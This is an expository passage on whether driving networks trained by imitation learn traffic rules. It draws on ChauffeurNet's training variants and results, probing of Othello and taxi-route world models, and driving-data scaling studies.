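The next version, M1, added invented mistakes to the training data. The program moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the new midpoint and the end. The second half of the curve showed the network how to return to its lane. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. Pomerleau had done something similar with shifted camera images, but ChauffeurNet's input was a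 drawing, so the program only had to redraw the scene.

Some of the altered paths ran through parked cars or over kerbs. The researchers kept them on purpose, because M2 added loss functions that penalised such driving directly. For each future moment, the network predicts B(x, y), the probability that the car will cover pixel (x, y). Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise. The collision loss is

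L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y),

where W and H are the width and height of the drawing, 400 pixels each. If the predicted car covers 50 pixels of a parked car with probability 0.8, the loss is 40/160,000, or 0.00025. Moving the path until that probability falls to 0.1 cuts the loss to about 0.00003.

With recorded driving alone, the network would soon stop learning from this loss, because human drivers rarely hit things and paths close to theirs produce almost no overlap to penalise. The altered paths supplied artificial collisions throughout training. A second loss of the same form penalised leaving the road, and a third penalised straying from the shape of the target path. The network also had to predict where other road users would go and which parts of the drawing were road. None of these losses had a term for traffic lights or stop signs, so what ChauffeurNet learned about signals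 still came from how people had driven.

When an altered path ran through a parked car, M2's collision loss penalised that path while its imitation loss rewarded copying it. M3 dealt with this conflict by halving the weight of imitation in every example. M4 instead switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, a method the researchers called imitation dropout.

### How the versions drove

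The researchers compared the five versions in three harder situations, with 20 simulated runs in each. The results in *ChauffeurNet* were as follows:

| Version | Passes a parked car | Hits the parked car | Recovers after leaving its path | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0: imitation with past motion hidden in half the examples | 20% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| M1: M0 plus altered paths | 55% | 45% | 50% | 95% |
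| M2: M1 plus the added losses | 40% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| M3: M2 with imitation at half weight | 55% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| M4: M2 with imitation dropout | 90% | 10% | 100% | 85% |

(In the remaining parked-car runs, M0 got stuck behind the car.)

Each run counts for five percentage points, so small differences mean little. M2 hit the parked car in 12 runs and M1 in 9, which could be chance, but the results show no sign that the added losses helped on their own. The losses seem to have needed imitation dropout. M3 and M4 gave imitation the same weight on average, but M4, which used dropout, passed the parked car in 18 runs and M3 in only 11.

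M4 was not better at everything. When it approached a slow car too fast, it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. Some runs with the parked car began at speeds that left too little time to steer round it, so M4's 10 per cent collision rate in that test is not an estimate of how often it would crash in traffic.

M0 had a smaller displacement error than M4 on 10,000 recorded examples, so an engineer choosing between them by open-loop evaluation would have picked M0, the version that never recovered from leaving its path.

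### Taking away the stop sign

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether M4 was responding to the right things. They ran each of 20 scenarios with and without stop signs in the drawing, and each of another 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. M4 behaved correctly every time.

This is the intervention test in closed loop, and ChauffeurNet passed it for stop signs. If the network had been stopping because of the shape of the junction or the trail of its own past positions, it should have kept stopping after the sign disappeared. But twenty scenarios is a small sample. If they were independent, a network that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all of them.

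The evidence for traffic lights is weaker. On a supplementary web page, Bansal and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the light turns from yellow to red and ChauffeurNet stops instead of following the vehicles ahead. This is the rare and informative case from the invented junction data above, where the light is red but the car in front isn't braking. It counts against the idea that ChauffeurNet merely followed traffic. But it is one drive, chosen by the researchers, and they report no test in which they changed only the light, although that would have been easy to do by drawing one line in a different grey.

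The removal tests also check only whether the model's behaviour changes when something relevant disappears. A good driver's behaviour should do that, but it should also stay the same when something irrelevant disappears. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Causal Agents*, a Google and Waymo study of later models that predict a car's path. For each scene, five people marked the road users that could influence the driver, and the researchers kept anyone whom at least one person had marked. On average, that was only 13 per cent of the road users present.

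Deleting all the irrelevant road users should have made no difference. For most examples it made very little, but in a minority the error changed by more than a metre. Averaged over all examples, the size of the change was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model. Some predictions improved, but even that is a sign that they depended on something irrelevant. More training data helped, as did randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training. ChauffeurNet's clean record with stop signs doesn't show whether it would have done better or worse than these models on such a test.

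Some recent tests include both parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) deletes a pedestrian from a driving model's input and, separately, makes the same scene look like night. The first edit should change the model's plan far more than the second. Researchers have also used removal tests on driving models that generate verbal explanations for their driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found only a weak link between the stated reasons and the driving.

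### What the drawing had already settled

To obey a red light, a driver has to find the light, see which colour is lit and know which lane it controls. ChauffeurNet did none of this, because its inputs came from a separate perception system. Bansal and colleagues compare that system to earlier work, including Fairfield and Urmson's *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011). In that work, a map made in advance records where each light is and what it controls, so the car's software only has to detect the state of a light at a known location. Waymo's maps also include the exact locations of traffic lights and stop signs, according to the company's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016).

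The perception system also had to recognize unfamiliar kinds of traffic light. When Waymo prepared to test in Austin, Texas, it found that most traffic lights there were horizontal, while those in its home town were vertical. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) describes how it collected more examples of horizontal lights for its database. A network that receives a drawing like ChauffeurNet's wouldn't need to learn anything new about these lights, because a red light of either shape is drawn as the same bright line along a lane.

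The network's input was therefore close to the r in the toy example at the start, which was 1 for red and 0 for green. ChauffeurNet still had to learn that a bright line means stopping, where to stop and how early to brake, all among other traffic. Learning this was a real achievement, but the shade was arbitrary. If the program had drawn red lights dark and green lights bright from the beginning, the network could presumably have learned to drive just as well.

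Bansal and colleagues didn't try the other three tests, and the drawing would have made the results hard to interpret. In the context test, a truck carrying traffic lights would appear as a box. If the perception system didn't assign those lights to a lane, ChauffeurNet would drive on correctly without having learned anything about where a signal applies.

The new-form and exception tests have the opposite problem. A police officer would appear as a box like any other pedestrian, and the drawing can't show a raised or waving hand, so the network couldn't obey the gesture. A careful driver who can't tell whether a light is green will slow down and look, but ChauffeurNet couldn't learn to do this because the drawing uses the same shade for unknown and green lights.

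For judging how safely the car drives, the whole system, including the map and the perception software, can rightly be treated as the driver. That system has information about which light governs which lane, but the information came from the people and programs that made the map, not from imitation. ChauffeurNet's success shows that a network can learn what drivers do about a red light when its input already specifies that the light is red and applies to its lane.

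The drawing did make the experiments much cleaner. Deleting a stop sign from it leaves no shadow or smudge, and moving the car half a metre doesn't require synthesizing a new camera image.

### Rare situations and other drivers

After the simulations, Waymo had M4 drive a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on a private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues judged it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning. It couldn't do U-turns, sometimes planned turns too wide to complete, and became too aggressive in some unfamiliar situations. Its limited view also made it hard to merge at T-junctions. The researchers noted that engineers could restrict the network's choice of path to enforce a legal limit such as the speed limit. The car would then obey that limit whether or not the network had learned it.

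The researchers thought more examples would help with some of these gaps, such as U-turns. For rare situations, and for those like merging where drivers constantly react to one another, they expected thorough practice in simulation to be key, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Other researchers later combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). This approach requires realistic simulated drivers, because a car that practises merging among drivers who always give way will learn to expect that.

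In *Learning to Drive*, a blog post about the project, Waymo argues that deep learning finds correlations in its training data but arguably can't build a causal model just by observing them, without a way to test what would happen if things were different. Engineers also need to know why an expert acted and what the expert was reacting to, which a recording of the drive doesn't specify. At the time, the planner in Waymo's cars combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and Waymo called the bar for replacing it with a fully learned system "incredibly high".

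## What board games and taxi routes show about learning rules from moves

It is hard to check what a driving network has learned about traffic rules, partly because nobody can write down exactly what those rules require in every situation. With board games and street maps, researchers know the rules completely, so they can train a network only on records of moves and compare what it learned with the truth. These experiments have produced the best evidence that a network trained by imitation can recover something that was not in its training data, along with some revealing failures.

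### Predicting moves in Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each record was just a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. They did not give the network the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that C4 is next to B4.

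One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. A second version learned from about 112,000 games by championship players, and 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. To test whether the first version had memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and retrained the network. Its error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

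### Reading the board with a probe

Whether a move is legal depends on where the discs are, so tracking the board would be a good way for a network to predict moves. Li and colleagues looked for the board in Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its output. The network has 512 of them at each layer after each move.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the network's activations. For each square, it calculates a weighted sum of the activations for every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1. If the weights are (1, 0) for "my disc", (−1, 0) for "your disc" and (0, 1) for "empty", the sums are 2, −2 and −1, so the probe answers "my disc". Researchers leave the network unchanged and fit only the probe's weights, using positions where they know the board,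 then test the probe on new positions.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the board position from the list of moves by itself. As a check, researchers also fit a probe to a network with random weights. If that probe does just as well, training didn't produce the information.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, and the probes got at least 20 per cent wrong. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network, compared with about 26 per cent on a random one. They concluded that the trained network represented the board, but in a complicated form.

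Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board in a simple form, recording whether each disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To identify a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine them in this either-or way. A linear probe trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6 per cent of them right.

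This result has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they formed similar representations of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the original network and got 99 per cent for the mine-or-yours probe. It also found that the linear black-or-white probe did no better than a prediction based only on where discs had been placed.

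Researchers often call a representation like this a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines the term as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data.

### Editing the board

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until their probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and let the network finish its prediction. If the new board had ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Judged against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so memorised games can't explain the result.

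Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The equivalent intervention in a driving model would be to find its internal representation of a red light, change it to green without altering the image, and see whether the car goes.

Even Othello-GPT used shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which the network first updates the board and then works out which moves are legal. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods work late in the game, when there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both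 the board and the shortcuts.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest route for each. They then trained a network, without giving it the map, to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far.

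The network did very well by the measures used for Othello. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time. The network produced the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal next moves is a weak test. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, would make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

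Their alternative uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. It implies that for any two different states, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other, though even the shortest such continuation may be long. This suggests two tests. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether, when two routes lead to different intersections, the network accepts some continuations after one but not the other.

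The compression test used 30 continuations generated after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them at least a 1 per cent probability after the other route. A pair failed if any continuation failed, which is a strict standard. If each continuation independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of failing, about half the pairs would fail.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Two further networks took the same tests. One learned from "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly changing the lengths of streets to imitate traffic, and the other from random walks through the city. (A token is one item in a route, such as a turn.)

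| Training routes | Training tokens | Network size (parameters) | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | Detour chance 10% | Detour chance 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 89 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

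The first network was fragile, failing on about a third of routes when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and only about a third of routes that long would include a detour at all. A single forced turn was therefore probably enough to ruin most routes that had one. This is the same distribution shift that affected Pomerleau's van when it drifted from the middle of the road.

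Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even the map for the network trained on random walks included streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not random.

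### Variety and quantity

The random-walk network was about 17 times larger than the shortest-route network and had 39 times as many training tokens, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of variety. The network trained on noisy routes helps separate these factors. It was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route network, yet it did no better than the shortest-route network on compression or detours. The random-walk network had less than three times as many tokens as the noisy-route network, and it coped even when half of its turns were detours.

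Variety is the most likely explanation. Efficient routes pass through each intersection in only a few ways and never include recovering from a wrong turn. Random walks enter intersections from every direction and are often badly placed to reach their destination. The useful variety came from these unusual situations rather than from broken rules, since every turn in the random walks was legal.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. When each turn had a 10 per cent chance of a forced move, 97 per cent of the random-game network's games remained legal, compared with only 5 per cent of the championship network's. The amount of training data is harder to rule out as the cause here, because the set of random games was nearly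 180 times larger.

Championship games also reflect strategy, whereas random legal games show only which moves the rules allow. Li and colleagues measured which squares influenced each network's predictions. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also influenced the network trained on championship games. Recordings of human driving resemble championship games in this respect, because drivers choose among legal actions according to habit and convenience.

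### A good map and a lost position

The strongest reply to the taxi study came two years later, when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a very accurate map. They could read 99.6 per cent of the intersections from its activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To test the streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection came first for 77 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93 per cent.

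The network used this map. When the researchers edited its internal representation of its position to an intersection beside the destination, it next made the turn that would finish the trip from there. This worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. Its representations of intersections overlap, so when the representation of the current intersection is weak, another can become the most active. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. This happened most often after at least 60 moves with the destination still 20 or more moves away. Such cases made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test data. Removing the interference from other intersections cut the probability of an illegal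 turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure.

They also concluded that the compression test had mostly measured how hard the rest of the trip was. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network's activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes, even though 94 of the pairs had failed the test. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

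This convincingly answers the claim that the random-walk network had no coherent map, but the shortest-route network is still fragile. A wrong map and a wrong position can both send a passenger down a street that doesn't exist, but the distinction matters to an engineer. A network that lacks a rule needs data that reveals it, while one that has the rule but loses track of its situation may need practice in situations where that happens.

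Changing the training task may also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note that a transformer, the type of network used in these experiments, can look back at every earlier step, so predicting the next one does not require it to summarise where it is now. They also train the network to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several turns at once and made a further change to the training. On the shortest-route data, this improved compression and the handling of occasional detours.

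### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network can also predict a process accurately without representing its cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The simulation used Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

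The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. If it already used forces to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to do this, but its predictions were poor. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit those predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

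The poor force predictions are the main finding. The strange formulas are less informative than they seem, because a program that fits formulas to bad predictions will return something strange.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the design of the network explained much of the failure. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned their order. More data helped, with diminishing returns, but using fewer bins helped much more.

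Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own errors. Pomerleau's shifted images and ChauffeurNet's altered paths had the same purpose. When the network was given 100 past positions, it represented the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. Johannes Kepler similarly described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When the network was given only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999.

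The ellipse-fitting version made more accurate long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict orbits does not favor Newton's method. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the original problem, but their result shows that a restriction chosen by engineers can determine which explanation a network learns from the same data.

The orbit study also tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board when learning something new. The researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 labelled move sequences at a time. A network that relied on the board should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no such training scored 0.71.

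A network trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves. The researchers concluded that it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict which moves were legal. This is consistent with the earlier probe results, since a probe that classifies 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only 77 per cent of the time.

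### From legal moves to traffic rules

A driving network can likewise do well by learning just enough to choose the next action. Behind a stationary car, the right action is to wait whether the light is red or green, so a network that didn't distinguish the two would make no error until the car ahead moved off. A distinction test for traffic would therefore have to cover more than the next action. A compression test could compare different ways of reaching the same red light, such as alone and in a queue.

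Probes and internal edits also work on systems that act in the physical world. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) used linear probes to read changes in a robot's situation from the middle layers of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. Other researchers have probed driving models trained on different amounts of data.

Othello-GPT's success is harder to transfer to driving. Every move in its training data depended on the board, and 20 million games contain over a billion moves, whereas most moments of driving contain no information about traffic lights. The random games also contained no illegal moves, so learning to predict moves meant learning which moves were legal. Human drivers sometimes run red lights, so predicting what they do is not the same as learning what the rules allow.

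Someone who can list the legal moves for every possible Othello position has nothing left to learn about the rules that determine them. Vafa and colleagues prove a version of this in the taxi study. They show that a network has recovered the whole system of rules if it identifies exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence. Their proof assumes a finite number of states with fixed rules for moving between them, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

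Traffic law has no such list. A red light is meant to keep streams of traffic from colliding, and drivers use that purpose to handle situations they have never faced, such as a light stuck on red for twenty minutes. The purpose is also harder to infer from recordings than the law of gravity is from orbits. Gravity shaped every orbit in the simulation, but recordings of careful drivers contain almost none of the collisions that red lights are meant to prevent.

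## Whether more driving data improves rule compliance

If recordings of careful drivers leave out much of what a traffic rule requires, an obvious remedy is to collect more recordings. Three companies have tested how far this helps in published scaling studies, in which they train similar models on larger and larger datasets and measure how performance changes.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used ONE-Drive, a dataset of about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) used 447,000 hours recorded while safety drivers drove the cars themselves. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2025) used up to 8,192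 hours from more than ten countries.

All three studies found that models predict human driving better as they get larger or train on more data. Their results differ on how much this improves the driving itself, and only the Li Auto study scores rule compliance separately.

### The price of a smaller error

Zheng and colleagues trained one design of model on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations. They then measured its average displacement error in open loop, on 1,300 demonstrations. The results roughly fit the formula

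Y = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188),

where X is the number of demonstrations and Y is the error on a rescaled measure. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the data by some factor always multiplies the error by the same amount, however much data there already is. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.188), or about 0.88, so it cuts the error by about 12 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.188) times the data, which is about 40 times as much. (The 0.6833 sets the scale and doesn't affect either result.)

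Going from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations should cut the error by about two-thirds. Halving the remaining error would take 160 million demonstrations, or roughly 1.2 million hours of driving.

The fit is good, with a correlation of −0.963 between the logarithms of data and error, but it includes only a handful of models. The formula also implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. That can't be right if drivers respond differently to the same situation, as they did in the toy example at the start.

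Naumann and colleagues therefore added a minimum error to their formula. With their smaller model, the error at the end of a three-second path fits y = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396), where x is the number of hours of data and y is again rescaled. At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.58, so unlimited data would cut the error by only about 7 per cent more. They estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 per cent improvement 29,000 and a 5 per cent improvement 273,000. The 5 per cent improvement would thus take 34 times as much data in total, whereas under Li Auto's formula it would take only about 31 per cent more.

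Such forecasts are uncertain. When the NVIDIA researchers fitted their formula to results from datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that reaching a certain level of error would take 4,793 hours of data, but it took 8,192. The error floor also depends on the model, because a larger image network reached the smaller one's best error with only about 3,000 hours. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) investigates another way to change the curve, by training the model to predict how the scene will develop as well as what the driver will do.

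An average error is also a poor measure of performance on rare manoeuvres. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8 per cent of the driving was lane keeping and 5.2 per cent was turning. If a model became 5 per cent more accurate on every turn, its overall error would fall by only about half a per cent. NVIDIA's categories don't separate junctions with traffic lights from other driving, so an improvement at those junctions could be just as hard to notice.

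### Scores from simulated driving

Zheng and colleagues also tested their models in closed loop, using 100 recorded scenes they had reconstructed in three dimensions. They scored each drive for safety, comfort, rule compliance, efficiency and navigation. Rule compliance made up 20 per cent of the total, so a car that broke every rule could still score 80 per cent if it did everything else perfectly.

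The closed-loop scores did not follow the power law. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The rule score rose overall, but unsteadily.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training that doesn't directly reward obeying the rules. The model has to infer the rules from examples of what drivers saw and where they went, and causal confusion can make it rely on the wrong cue. This is plausible, since in the invented junction data above, ignoring the light and following the car ahead barely raised a policy's average loss. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, for example by changing a signal and leaving everything else the same.

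The unevenness may also be partly chance. If a model obeys the rules in 80 of 100 independently chosen scenes, the standard error is four percentage points. Testing every model on the same scenes makes comparisons more precise than that, but differences between training runs add noise. The researchers acknowledge that their closed-loop scenes don't fully match their open-loop ones, so the choice of scenes could explain some of the difference between the two results.

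Waymo's study found a much more consistent improvement. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to find the best way to divide increasing amounts of computation between a larger model and more training examples. Their results suggest that with ten times the computation, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

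They then trained these models briefly to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some of the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded paths, while others reacted to the car. A scenario counted as a failure if the car crashed, or if it got significantly farther or less far along the route than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computation increased, although the researchers say that the range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law. (They describe the Li Auto study as finding a power law in closed loop too, but its current version reports that it didn't.)

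This is good evidence that scale can improve closed-loop driving, but Waymo's measure of failure mostly reflects how far the car departs from what the human driver did. A car that ran a long red light would usually fail, because it would get much farther than a driver who waited. A car that rolled slowly through a stop sign would gain only a second or two and would probably pass. If the human had driven through a red light, a car could fail for stopping at it.

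Naumann and colleagues got the least encouraging result. They tested their models in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours of driving, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although open-loop error kept falling with more data.

| | Li Auto | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
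| Largest dataset | 30,000 hours | 447,000 hours | 8,192 hours |
| What the model receives | Camera images, laser scans and the state of the light | Positions of road users, road layout and the state of the light | Camera images |
| What the researchers increased | Data | Data, model size and computation | Data, with some tests of larger models |
| Closed-loop test | 100 reconstructed scenes | 30-second scenarios with other traffic | Two motorway scenarios |
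| Closed-loop result | Rule score rose unsteadily | Fewer failures with scale | No improvement after 256 hours |

(All three models also receive some information about the route or the next manoeuvre.)

### Why the studies disagree

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found a poor match between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs. Waymo used one simple design and changed only its scale. This difference may explain why Waymo's results conflict with some earlier work, but Li Auto and NVIDIA also used one basic design, and they still found that closed-loop gains slowed or stopped.

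Model size may partly explain the different results. Waymo enlarged its models along with the data, and a model of fixed size may be unable to use everything in a larger dataset. But NVIDIA also tried a larger image network and larger planning layers, and neither raised performance above the plateau.

The simulators also differ in the inputs they must supply. Waymo's models receive a list of positions and speeds, which a simulator can provide in the same form as in training. The Li Auto and NVIDIA models receive images, and a simulated street never looks exactly like a real one. NVIDIA tried to reduce this difference by altering its training images, but did not succeed.

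Waymo's method may also have helped the car stay on course. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The car followed one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress, so a single strange prediction would have had little effect. The models also chose from a fixed set of small movements, which the researchers suspect limits how much errors accumulate. This fits the theoretical results above, in which copying an expert was safer when actions were discrete. NVIDIA's model, by contrast, produced one continuous path, and its researchers attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift. They suggest adding examples of recovery, as DAgger does.

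The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Waymo's result refutes the general claim that imitation stops improving closed-loop driving after a few hundred hours of data. NVIDIA's plateau shows that more recordings don't always improve driving, even when the task is staying in a lane.

### Models that already have the state of the light

The Li Auto car has seven cameras, but its planner also receives the state of the traffic light as a separate input. Waymo's models receive each light's position and recent states, along with the perception system's confidence in them. So neither study shows that a model learned to recognize a light's state from camera images. As with ChauffeurNet, another system supplied the light's state, and the models had to learn only how drivers respond to it.

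A model given Waymo's confidence value, which ChauffeurNet's drawing lacked, could learn to slow down when perception is uncertain. But the study doesn't report whether any of the models learned to do so.

The separate input also affects how to interpret Li Auto's unsteady rule score. If some of the violations happened at red lights and the input was correct, the planner had the right information and failed to act on it. Zheng and colleagues don't report traffic-light violations separately, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

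Of the three models, only NVIDIA's would have to find a traffic light in an image. Most of the experiments used a single front camera, with images reduced to 734 by 270 pixels, in which a distant light would be very small. The closed-loop tests measured lane keeping on motorways, so they couldn't show whether more data had taught the model to recognise a red light.

### Adding the right examples

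More data may help most when engineers choose it carefully. Zheng and colleagues sorted their demonstrations into 23 types of situation and picked two that the model handled poorly, changing lanes near a side road and joining a main road from a side road. They added examples of both while keeping the dataset at 2 million demonstrations.

| Situation | Examples | Average error | Change in error | Change the power law predicts if all data grew this much |
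|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | – | – |
| | 7,218 (1.5 times) | 0.711 | −10% | −7% |
| | 21,836 (4.4 times) | 0.529 | −33% | −24% |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 | – | – |
| | 1,485 (2.3 times) | 0.653 | −17% | −15% |
| | 2,569 (4.0 times) | 0.593 | −25% | −23% |

(The paper describes the smaller increases as doubling, although they were 45 and 131 per cent. It also gives the final improvement as 22.8 per cent, but its own error figures imply 24.6.)

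The last column shows the error reduction that the study's power law predicts if the whole dataset grows by the same factor. Adding examples of only one type reduced the error on that type slightly more than this, with far less data. Fewer than 2,000 extra examples of joining a main road cut the error on that maneuver by about a quarter, while increasing the whole dataset fourfold would have taken 6 million.

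These are open-loop errors in lane changes and merges, so they don't show that targeted data improves obedience to signals. But they make it reasonable to expect that a few thousand well-chosen examples of an unusual signal would help more than millions of ordinary examples.

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing such data automatically. The method divides the available recordings into groups, such as one for each city, and uses small experiments to estimate how much n more clips from each group would improve the model's score. The estimated gain is a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)), where a is the largest gain the group can provide and τ determines how quickly the gains level off. The program repeatedly adds a clip from the group with the largest estimated immediate gain.

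Suppose, with invented numbers, that clips from city A could eventually add 4 points to the score, with τ = 1,000, while clips from city B could add 2, with τ = 200. The first clip from A adds about 0.004 points and the first from B about 0.01, so the program starts with B. After 183 clips from B, the next one adds about as much as the first from A would, so the program starts to draw on A as well.

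The method matched the performance of a model trained on the full dataset while using 42 per cent fewer clips. The score it improved combines nine measures, including obeying traffic lights, so the result doesn't show how much that measure improved. Engineers could use the same method to improve traffic-light compliance specifically, but they would need a simulator or a program that can recognise violations, so someone must already have written down the rule.

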